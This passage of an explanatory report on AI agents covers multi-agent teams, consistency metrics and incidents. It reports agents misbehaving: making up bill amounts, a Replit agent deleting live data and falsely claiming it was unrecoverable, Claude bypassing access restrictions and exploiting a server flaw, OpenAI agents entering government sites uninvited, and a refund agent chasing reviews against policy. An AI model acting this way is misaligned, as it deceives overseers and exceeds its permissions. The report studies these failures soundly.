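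The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Much of the failure came from early decisions. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then spent days building on those conclusions. Huo and colleagues described the same cascade of errors, which here took place over most of a week.

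The agents also responded to criticism mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which addressed the comments more than it improved the research. Each could ask a separate AI reviewer to assess its draft. Over fifteen rounds, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. Kirgis and colleagues found no attempt to deceive the reviewer. Wang and colleagues, however, found that in one office task an agent that could not read scanned bills made up plausible amounts and delivered a complete spreadsheet. They suspect that training encourages this when it rewards a model for producing a file but does not check the contents.

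Long runs can also weaken or erase instructions, because the software has to shorten earlier text when it no longer fits in the model's context. Both research papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one of the two agents used the review that the researchers had bought for it. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though their own reviewer was still rejecting the work.

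With no accepted papers, the cost per accepted paper cannot be calculated. More runs that failed in the same way would only raise the total cost.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had already answered the questions themselves. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had made no progress. To check whether the result depended on one model, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed in most of the same ways, although it used up its model budget in just over two days. They disclose that some of their core team were already known to doubt that AI would soon improve itself out of control, and they published their reviews and part of the logs so that others can check their interpretation.

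In an earlier experiment by members of the same team, a similar agent built and released an iPhone app. The difference is probably how easily the agent can test its work. A crash is an obvious reason to try again, but a weak experiment can run without errors, so the agent has to judge for itself that the result proves little.

### One agent or several

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dividing a task among several agents improves the result. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the designs had the same tools and instructions and a similar limit on total computation, so each member of a team had fewer turns than an agent working alone.

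The table shows two of the four team designs. In one, a coordinating agent divides the task, collects the results and checks them. In the other, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers without comparing them. The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% means success on the financial tasks rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success | Team with a coordinator | Separate agents |
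|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Work on a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Fixing reported software faults | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |

Across all tasks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did well on financial analysis because its parts are largely independent. One agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news about it, and the coordinator then combines their findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks depend on each other. A single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed to be a separate job, and used much of its budget on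 messages. Each message also carries only a summary of the information its sender has, so a team can lose context even in a short task.

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold is rough, since adding a coordinator also worsened results on the command-line tasks, where the single agent's success rate was well below 45%. Their full statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it. The study used AI models from 2025, and teams should help even less on tasks like these as single agents improve.

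The paper reports that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. The amplification figure also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for the other measures of coordination.

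Whether a team is worth its cost depends on how expensive it is to review the work. Kim and colleagues put the average overhead of a team with a coordinator at 285%, so a run costs about 3.85 times as much as a single agent's. Suppose this average holds for the financial tasks, and let c be the cost of a single agent's run and v the cost of a review. Leaving out rework, the team gives the cheaper accepted result when

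(3.85c + v) ÷ 0.631 < (c + v) ÷ 0.349, or v > about 2.5c.

If a run costs $1 and an analyst's review costs $20, the team is a much better choice, because the client pays for fewer reviews of failed work. If software can check the answer for almost nothing, running the single agent again is cheaper.

Adding agents increases the need for coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in web development, the amount of text each agent processed was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. The total amount grew with every agent added beyond that point, so the low amount per agent does not mean that eight agents are the cheapest way to build an application.

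Kim and colleagues did not test a fixed workflow using the same models, so their results do not show when an agent's freedom is worth having. The Android experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to that comparison. In it, a script that an agent had written did almost as well as the agent itself. On such routine tasks, freedom seems to add little to quality once somebody has worked out the steps.

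### Klarna's customer service

According to CX Dive, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, with an average resolution time of under two minutes. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that the assistant did the work of 700 employees. Finextra reported that Klarna's workforce had shrunk from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because the company did not replace people who left. That reduction covers the whole company, so it does not measure what the assistant saved.

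In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna began trialling a new kind of customer-service job for people, and he said customers should always be able to reach a human.

CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* describes this as a refinement of Klarna's use of AI, and the evidence favours that reading, although many took it as a retreat. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first", and CX Dive reported that the assistant was still handling two-thirds of enquiries. The new staff were partly meant to replace workers at outside contractors. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that by early 2026 Klarna put the assistant's work at the equivalent of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 700. Klarna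 seems to have kept the assistant for routine questions and spent more on people for the rest.

All the performance figures come from Klarna, which reports no comparison group. They don't show how freely the assistant chooses its own steps. The number of chats and the time per chat measure how much work it does, but calculating a cost per accepted result would require the share of customers whose problem it solved. The closest figure Klarna gives is a 25% drop in repeat issues since the launch. This is encouraging, but some of the drop could come from customers who gave up.

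## Inconsistent behaviour and when it can be accepted

Consistency means doing the same task the same way each time. Agents are often inconsistent, like the one that missed five laboratory reports in its first round and none a week later.

### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model first gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands. Software called a decoder turns the scores into probabilities and often draws the next token at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance enters the draw:

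probability of token i = e^(sᵢ ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of e^(sⱼ ÷ T) over all tokens j),

where s is a token's score. The table applies this to an invented moment in the refund case, treating each action as a single token.

| Next action | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue the refund | 55% | 73% | 100% |
| Query the courier | 30% | 22% | 0% |
| Pass the case to staff | 15% | 5% | 0% |

At a temperature of 0, the decoder always takes the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it samples tokens using a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same numbers whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. A developer can therefore repeat a run exactly if everything else stays the same.

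Identical requests to an AI model often get different outputs, partly because of how computers add numbers. They round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which argues that the changing load on the servers is the main reason why outputs differ. The answer a shop's customer gets from an AI agent can thus depend on how busy the model's provider is.

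These numerical differences are tiny. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significantly affect those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. They matter most when two actions have similar scores, as they might for a kettle delivered 33 days ago.

The agent may also receive different information from one run to the next. A courier's website may respond on Monday but time out on Tuesday, in which case the software around the model either retries or continues without the website's information. An order that was 30 days old yesterday is 31 days old today. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a fixed random seed cannot keep a web page or a database row unchanged. The provider may also update the model.

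The people an agent deals with also vary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had an agent run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation 5.

Small differences grow because each turn builds on the ones before. If the agent happens to query the courier first and reads "left with neighbour", it may start to investigate a missing parcel instead of a cracked lid. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require facts from more than one passage of text. By the second step, the runs had diverged on about half of the questions with the open model Llama 3.1 70B, but on only 4% to 6% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The models also took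 a greater variety of routes on questions that took more steps.

### The route and the result

An agent can take different routes to the same result. If it searches the orders first in one run and queries the courier first in another, but refunds £29 both times, the customer cannot tell the runs apart. Two runs can also use the same tools in the same order and end differently, for example if the agent enters £29 in the payment tool in one run and £92 in the other.

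*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes between the order in which an agent calls tools, the inputs it gives each tool and its final reply. It starts from the hypothesis that the order varies much less than the inputs. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied their order. Both could be true. For a refund, the inputs matter more than the order, because an agent can call the right tool and still refund the wrong amount if it enters one wrong number.

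The steps an agent takes still matter when a rule governs them. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with a second language model playing the customer. They count a task as a success if the database ends in the right state and the agent has told the customer what the customer needed to know. They acknowledge that an agent can pass this test after returning an item without asking the customer to confirm, even though the shop's policy requires confirmation. Costs are also hard to budget when the steps vary between runs, so *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) proposes a score that compares runs turn by turn.

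### What an average success rate hides

Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. It contrasts with the older pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If pₜ is the agent's chance of success on task t, then

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ, and pass^k = average of pₜᵏ.

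Two agents can both succeed 90% of the time but differ in consistency. A variable agent has a 90% chance of solving each task, while a steady agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Variable agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | more than 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 0.9⁸ = 43% | 90% |

The two agents have the same average because it depends only on the number of successes, not on which tasks succeed. They are the extremes for an average success rate of 90%. Any agent with that average has a pass^8 between 43% and 90%, which is higher the more its failures are concentrated on particular tasks.

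An agent that fails consistently is usually easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. Suppose an agent always fails on orders paid for with a gift voucher. Once the shop knows this, it can use a line of code to send those orders to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest unchecked. A developer can also reproduce the failure and see at once whether a repair works. If the failures are unpredictable, a clerk has to check every order. Testing is also harder, because a developer needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs in one run out of ten (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95).

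Somebody has to find the tasks on which a consistent agent always fails, and running it again will never solve them. Its failures may also all affect the same people, such as customers who write in a second language. Where software can recognise a right answer, an agent that fails at random is better, because a second attempt would raise a 90% success rate to 99%.

### How errors add up over a long task

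Most agents take many steps to complete a task, and an error at any step can spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and errors go uncorrected, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, names this compounding among the main limits of agents on long tasks. But the calculation assumes that an error is final, and agents correct many of their own. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the probability becomes

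(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs half its errors completes 61% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine in ten errors, it completes 90%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. However, an agent has to notice an error before it can repair it.

Errors are also rarely independent. When they cluster within runs, more runs succeed than the table suggests, although each failed run may do more damage. In the extreme case, 1% of all steps fail but they all belong to the same 1% of runs, so the other 99% contain no errors. It is more dangerous when the same error recurs across runs. If every run misreads the same clause of the refund policy, the shop makes the same mistake with every customer the clause applies to, and running the agent again won't reveal the mistake.

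### Whether consistency has kept pace with capability

In the 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, the best agent used GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models. It succeeded on 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was just under 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if the agent had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it always solved the same tasks and always failed the rest. The agent was therefore dependable on some tasks and erratic on others.

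The researchers set the agent's temperature to 0 and the simulated customer's to 1. Much of the variation probably came from the simulated customer wording the same request differently, so the result reflects how well the agent handles different phrasing as well as how consistently it responds to identical requests. This is arguably the better test for a shop, since real customers rarely send identical emails.

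Researchers still use pass^k, for example in *CAST* (2026), which concerns training agents to be more reliable. The broadest recent comparison comes from Rabanser and colleagues, whose 15 models date from early 2024 to mid-2026 and include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ran each task five times, with the temperature at 0 wherever a model allowed it, and scored the consistency of results as

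the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task that it solves three times out of five scores 0.04. The score flatters agents slightly, because with only five runs an agent whose success depended on the toss of a coin would average 0.2.

Consistency was low for all 15 models. Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but consistency improved little. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. Other aspects of reliability did improve. For instance, recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate.

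So consistency has not kept pace, as far as this study can show. It uses only one agent design for each of its two task sets, and the airline set is small because 24 of the original 50 tasks contained errors. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a temperature of 0 may make agents look more consistent than they are in use.

One objection is that better models will solve the problem, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Arithmetic partly supports the objection, since pass^8 cannot be lower than 92% when the average success rate is 99%. Consistency therefore matters most for work on which agents succeed often enough to be useful but still fail regularly.

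Mehta's experiment gives more detailed numbers, but for older models and simpler tasks. The agent could only search for a document, read it or give an answer. The temperature was 0.7.

| Model | Correct answers | Different routes in ten runs | Questions on which three runs agree | Correct when three runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 2.3 | 61.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 2.4 | 55.2% | 88.1% |
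| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 4.2 | 53.8% | 87.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 3.2 | 64.7% | 73.4% |

When the ten runs took at most two routes, the models answered 82% to 87% of questions correctly. When they took four or more, accuracy fell to 41% to 65%. Part of the gap arises because hard questions cause both errors and variation. After Mehta accounted for difficulty, the link between variation and errors remained for three models but disappeared for Claude.

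The models also differed less than a single test would suggest. When Mehta simulated comparisons with one run per question, the four models came out in the wrong order 29% of the time. An organisation that tries each model only once may therefore choose the wrong one.

### When variation is acceptable

Variation does little harm when somebody can easily check the result. If a program has to pass automated tests, it doesn't matter that the agent wrote it differently yesterday. Variation can even help, because a new attempt may succeed where the last one failed, but only if the errors are reasonably independent. Mehta found that on between 5.5% and 10% of questions, depending on the model, the model took nearly the same route every time and got a wrong answer, so repeating those questions wastes money.

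Some tasks also have several good answers. A shop that asks for ten slogans for a new kettle wants ten different ones, and an agent that proposed the same slogans every time would be consistent but not useful. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about brainstorming, and add that an agent that varies its approach may get past an obstacle that would stop a more rigid agent.

Inconsistent behaviour is also easier to accept when people can reverse its effects. A clerk can correct a badly sorted email in seconds. A shop can still pay a refund that an agent wrongly refused, but only the customers who complain will get their money.

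Equal treatment is harder to reconcile with variation. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request in three runs out of five. A customer who is refused and learns that someone else got a refund in the same circumstances has a grievance, and the airline may face a legal claim. Customers can also exploit the variation. If the agent wrongly approves an invalid claim 10% of the time, a customer who submits it seven times has a 52% chance of at least one approval (pass@7), so the company needs a way to recognise repeated claims.

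The law may also require consistency. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including some used in education and the administration of justice, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently" in those respects. These duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. As Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the Act does not define consistency, and assessors tend to check whether measures such as accuracy change over time. A system that decides 90% of cases correctly every month could pass such a test even if it decided the same case differently on consecutive days. The test is even less suitable where no single answer is right, such as in dividing up limited housing assistance.

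An agent's decisions are harder to audit when the steps it takes to reach them vary. An auditor who reruns a decision may get a different result, and then has to rely on records of the original run.

Even rare inconsistency is unacceptable when an agent must keep to a safety limit. An agent that respects the shop's £100 limit in 99.9% of cases breaks it about ten times in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason: an average can hide rare but severe failures. The payment tool itself should enforce such a limit.

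### Are people any more consistent?

People are inconsistent too. Two clerks may disagree about the kettle delivered 33 days ago, and one clerk may be more generous on Monday than on Friday. This is a fair reason not to demand perfect consistency from an agent that replaces people, but it doesn't apply when the agent replaces a script, which would have treated identical requests alike.

An organisation would have to give the same cases to its staff and to the agent to find out which is more consistent. Neither Mehta nor Rabanser and colleagues tested people. Consistency is easier to measure in agents, because the organisation can run one on the same case a hundred times, while a clerk would remember the case by the second attempt.

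That memory also helps people work consistently. A clerk who allowed an exception last week can recall it, or ask a colleague what the shop usually does. The agent starts each case with only the text the software supplies. People can also explain a decision, though not always accurately. An agent can produce an explanation too, but Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what shaped its behaviour.

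The larger difference is in how mistakes spread. A clerk who applies the policy too strictly affects only her own customers, and other clerks make different mistakes. Copies of an agent share one model and one set of instructions, so an error in interpreting the policy affects every customer. An update to the model can also change how the shop treats all its customers overnight. An agent could therefore be a greater risk than the clerks even if its decisions vary less from case to case.

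### Ways to reduce variation and what they cost

The simplest way to make an agent more consistent is to lower the temperature. In a small test by Mehta with 20 questions and five runs each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took a single route per question at a temperature of 0, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 routes and Llama averaged 2.3. Accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its level at 0.7. The main drawback is the loss of variety, since an agent that always does the same thing gains nothing from a second attempt. Users also can't set the temperature on many reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

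Providers can also remove the numerical differences. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), exact repetition is a solvable engineering problem, but the methods slow the servers down. One method limits the slowdown by enforcing exact repetition only for the requests that need it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against fully deterministic models, accepts that engineers can remove many of the causes of these differences, though with drawbacks. An organisation that rents a model usually can't do this itself, because it doesn't control the servers.

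Exact repetition is also less useful than it sounds. Guaranteeing the same output for the same input helps a developer reproduce a fault, but two customers who describe the same cracked lid in different words may still get different answers.

A shop can keep using one version of the model for as long as the provider runs it, and repeat its tests before moving to another. The shop then waits longer for improvements. Hydari and Iqbal also recommend recording the context and the tools' results, so that a developer can replay a run under the same conditions. An auditor can use these records to see what information the agent had, but they do not make its next decision more consistent. They also contain customers' personal data, which the shop has to protect.

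Fixed code can take over decisions that must always come out the same, such as whether a request falls within the 30-day limit. However, that code would refuse a late request from a customer who had first written in time, unless the developer had allowed for that exception. A less restrictive option is to check each of the agent's actions before it runs. Xu describes systems in which a tool accepts only inputs in a set format and software checks them against the organisation's policy. This stops some wrong actions but leaves the agent free to choose among the permitted ones.

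The shop can also run the agent several times on each case. In Mehta's experiment, taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 percentage points, because the runs often shared the same mistake. Acting only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the four models. Under this rule, Claude would answer about 62 of 100 questions and get 7 or 8 of those wrong, compared with 18 or 19 wrong if it answered all 100. People would have to handle the other 38, and each case would cost three times as much to run. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rule raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

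Disagreement between runs was also a better sign of error than the agent's own stated confidence. Mehta measured how often each method ranked a wrongly answered question as more doubtful than a correctly answered one. Guessing would score 50%. Disagreement between runs scored 65% to 74% for the three models tested, while asking the model how sure it was scored 48% to 55%.

A shop that uses this method has to keep the payment tool out of the repeated runs, or it could refund the same kettle three times. Each run should only propose a decision, and the software should pay once if the proposals match. Mehta warns that runs may disagree more on unusual requests or in less common languages, so the method may send those customers to staff more often, and they would wait longer for an answer.

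## How agents go beyond what they were asked to do

An agent that gives the same answer every time can still do something nobody at the organisation wanted. The instruction may leave out a rule that staff take for granted, or the agent may have access to more than the job needs. It may pursue a metric that only approximates the real aim, or treat a barrier meant to stop it as a problem to solve. Incidents often combine several of these causes.

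### Instructions with gaps

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the instructions, which told the model to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent lost money. Employees talked it into selling them goods, particularly tungsten cubes, well below cost.

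Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which its shop agent had newer models, better tools and revised instructions. Loss-making weeks became rare, but the agent still made strange decisions. An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shop agent and a second agent, acting as its chief executive, were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, the shop agent tried to hire that person as a security officer, although it had no authority to employ anyone. It offered $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

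A new shop assistant might not know about the onion law either, but he would know without being told that he can't hire people, because he understands his role in the business. An agent has to work out its role from the text it receives, and where the text doesn't cover something, it relies on habits from its training. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. If that is right, agents fill gaps in their instructions in favour of whoever is asking.

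Better instructions fixed some of this, including the unwise discounts. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic. A procedure helps with requests that nobody foresaw, though it removes some of the freedom that distinguishes an agent from a workflow.

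Ordinary customers would probably mislead an agent less often than the shop's customers did, because those were Anthropic employees trying to trick it for fun, and the company had added no special defences. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at the Wall Street Journal went further and got the agent to give away its entire stock. Some real customers also want free goods, though, and they have more to gain from persisting than the employees did.

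Andon Labs has since taken a three-year lease on a real shop in San Francisco, at $7,500 a month, and given an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop had made sales by August 2026 but no profit, although Luna had been told to make one.

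The dismissal in Stan's title shows that an agent can also lose track of a written instruction. Luna forgot the attendance policy it had drawn up. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but for months Luna only issued warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after people at Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider. They then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Luna departed from its policy by doing too little, which is harder to spot than an illegal action such as the onion contract.

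### Permissions wider than the task

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, whose service builds programs from written requests, deleted live data belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI. NDTV reports that this happened during his 12-day experiment with the tool. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit was then using the same database for previewing a program, testing it and running the finished version. An agent that needed to change test data could therefore also delete live data.

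The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the earlier data. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself. The false answer was arguably as dangerous as the deletion, since a less stubborn user might have believed it and given up. The program was only a demonstration, but heise online puts the loss at about 100 hours of his work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The case is a poor guide to Replit's present product because the company has since changed it. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the program. According to Replit's documentation, development databases have run on different infrastructure from live ones since December 2025, and the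 live database opens as read-only in the company's database tool.

An agent can go beyond its task when an organisation lets it log in with an employee's full account. The employee may have permission to delete customer records because she needs to do it twice a year. An agent that only has to look up addresses gets the same permission, and a written instruction to leave the records alone works only as long as the model follows it. Technical limits on the agent's access would help more than a cleverer model.

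### A number in place of the purpose

Counting reviews or sales is far easier than judging whether a customer was treated properly, so people tend to give agents the count as a target. An agent may then improve the count in a way that defeats the target's purpose.

The most fitting example comes from Știrile ProTV, a Romanian news outlet relaying a CNBC report. According to the outlet, IBM discovered a customer-service agent that had begun approving refunds outside the company's policy. The approvals earned the agent positive reviews, and it optimised for those reviews instead of following the policy. The case is poorly documented, since the account is third-hand and omits the company's name and the number of refunds.

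It also leaves out how the reviews influenced the agent. A language model learns from its work only if somebody trains it further on the results or the surrounding software puts earlier results into its context. The company may well have done one of these to improve its service.

The incentive itself is easy to reproduce. Suppose the kettle shop receives 1,000 refund requests averaging £30, of which 700 are valid, and customers leave 4.8 stars after a refund and 2 stars after a refusal. (All the figures are invented.)

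| | Average review | Cost of invalid refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent follows the policy | 3.96 stars | £0 |
| Agent approves everything | 4.8 stars | £9,000 |

A manager who watches only the reviews would see the second agent as a clear improvement.

Anthropic's shop provides better data on a similar problem. The company had introduced the chief executive agent partly to stop the shop agent from giving so many discounts. The chief executive set the shop agent targets, such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite its chief executive. The results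 show that a problem can shrink on the measure people are watching and continue in another form, although they don't prove that either agent was aiming for a lower discount count.

### Carrying on past a barrier

When an agent's action is refused, the model receives a few words of text, just as it does after any other error. The model has to tell the two apart, because the organisation wants the agent to look elsewhere for a page that has moved, but usually wants it to stop if the page's owner has closed it to outsiders. A model that is better at getting round other errors is also better at getting round refusals.

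Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of Claude bypassing restrictions that someone had deliberately set. In some cases, it reached data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it got past the limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

A person asked to pay for data would normally check whether their employer wants to pay. The agent could do the same, or report that it could not get the data. Organisations discourage this when they accept only finished work, as in the research experiment described earlier, where each agent had to submit a paper. Telling the agent when it should give up removes some of that pressure, but the model still has to recognise when it is in that situation.

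### Developers' agents on other people's systems

In 2026 several developers found that agents they controlled had reached real systems without permission. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data about Australia's public health insurance, and accessed public and non-public files. The data were not sensitive, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

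OpenAI did not inform the agency that runs the portal until September. At a later parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but admitted it should have spoken up much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things people had not intended.

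The cases Anthropic published in October also involved real websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Besides getting past restrictions, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it has found as minimal and considers them much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. It notified the agencies, but it names none of the organisations and gives few details, to avoid exposing weaknesses. Outsiders therefore largely have to trust its judgement of severity.

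These cases are a poor guide to what happens when an office gives an agent invoices to process. The agent in the Medicare case was an internal one working on a research task without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Developers also run models that are still in training, often with harder tasks and more freedom than a customer would give them. Such cases show that an agent can break into a system nobody asked it to enter, which was speculation a few years ago, but they can't show how often a finished product with its safeguards on would do the same.

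This is only partly reassuring for an office. Some of Anthropic's cases came from internal use rather than tests, so artificial conditions do not explain all of them. An office agent also often has a password already, and if the organisation has given it full access, as Replit's agent had, it can damage the customer database without any skill at breaking in.

### How far one mistake spreads

People forget rules, chase bonuses and use the wrong password too. Agents can spread the same mistake further before anyone reacts. A rough estimate of the damage is

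wrong actions = actions per hour × share affected × hours until somebody notices.

Suppose a large retailer's agents settle 1,000 refund requests an hour and misread a clause that affects 2% of them. They make 20 wrong decisions an hour, so if the fault appears on Friday evening and a manager notices it 60 hours later, they will have made 1,200. A clerk who misreads the same clause and settles six requests an hour makes about one wrong decision in an eight-hour day.

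The last factor can be large because many errors produce no error message. Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft calls this "silent failure at scale" in the report that Știrile ProTV relays. The same report describes a drinks manufacturer whose AI system did not recognise new holiday labels on the cans. The system took the labels as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. This story is also second-hand, from a security executive at another firm, and the system may not have been an agent in the sense used here. But any system that can act repeatedly on a wrong reading could fail in the same way.

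Errors spread further when an organisation runs many copies of one agent, because the copies share the same faults. Suppose each of 50 clerks has a 2% chance of misreading a badly worded clause in the refund policy, independently of the others. If the organisation replaces them with 50 copies of an agent that has the same 2% chance, and every copy reads the clause the same way, there is a 2% chance that all 50 will misread it.

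| Number who misread the clause | 50 clerks | 50 copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 98% |
| 1 to 4 | 63% | 0% |
| 5 to 49 | 0.3% | 0% |
| All 50 | practically 0% | 2% |

On average, one in 50 misreads the clause, whether the shop uses clerks or copies of the agent. With the clerks, the shop has a small problem in just under two thirds of cases, and a colleague may notice it because the other clerks decide differently. With the agent, the shop usually has no problem but occasionally has a very large one, and nobody nearby is deciding differently. Real clerks share some misunderstandings, for instance from the same training course, and real copies vary from run to run, so the actual difference is less extreme.

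Shared faults also weaken checks by a second agent. If one agent makes a mistake in 10% of cases and an independent checker misses 10% of those, 1% get through. If the checker has the same blind spots, up to 10% get through. Anthropic noticed this in its shop, where the AI chief executive ran on the same model as the shop agent and shared many of its deficiencies. Neither agent identified the problem with the onion contract. A check by the same kind of model can still help. In the research experiment, the main agents caught every result that their helpers had invented. An agent can detect invented results by looking up the records, but it may have no information showing that a business idea is bad.

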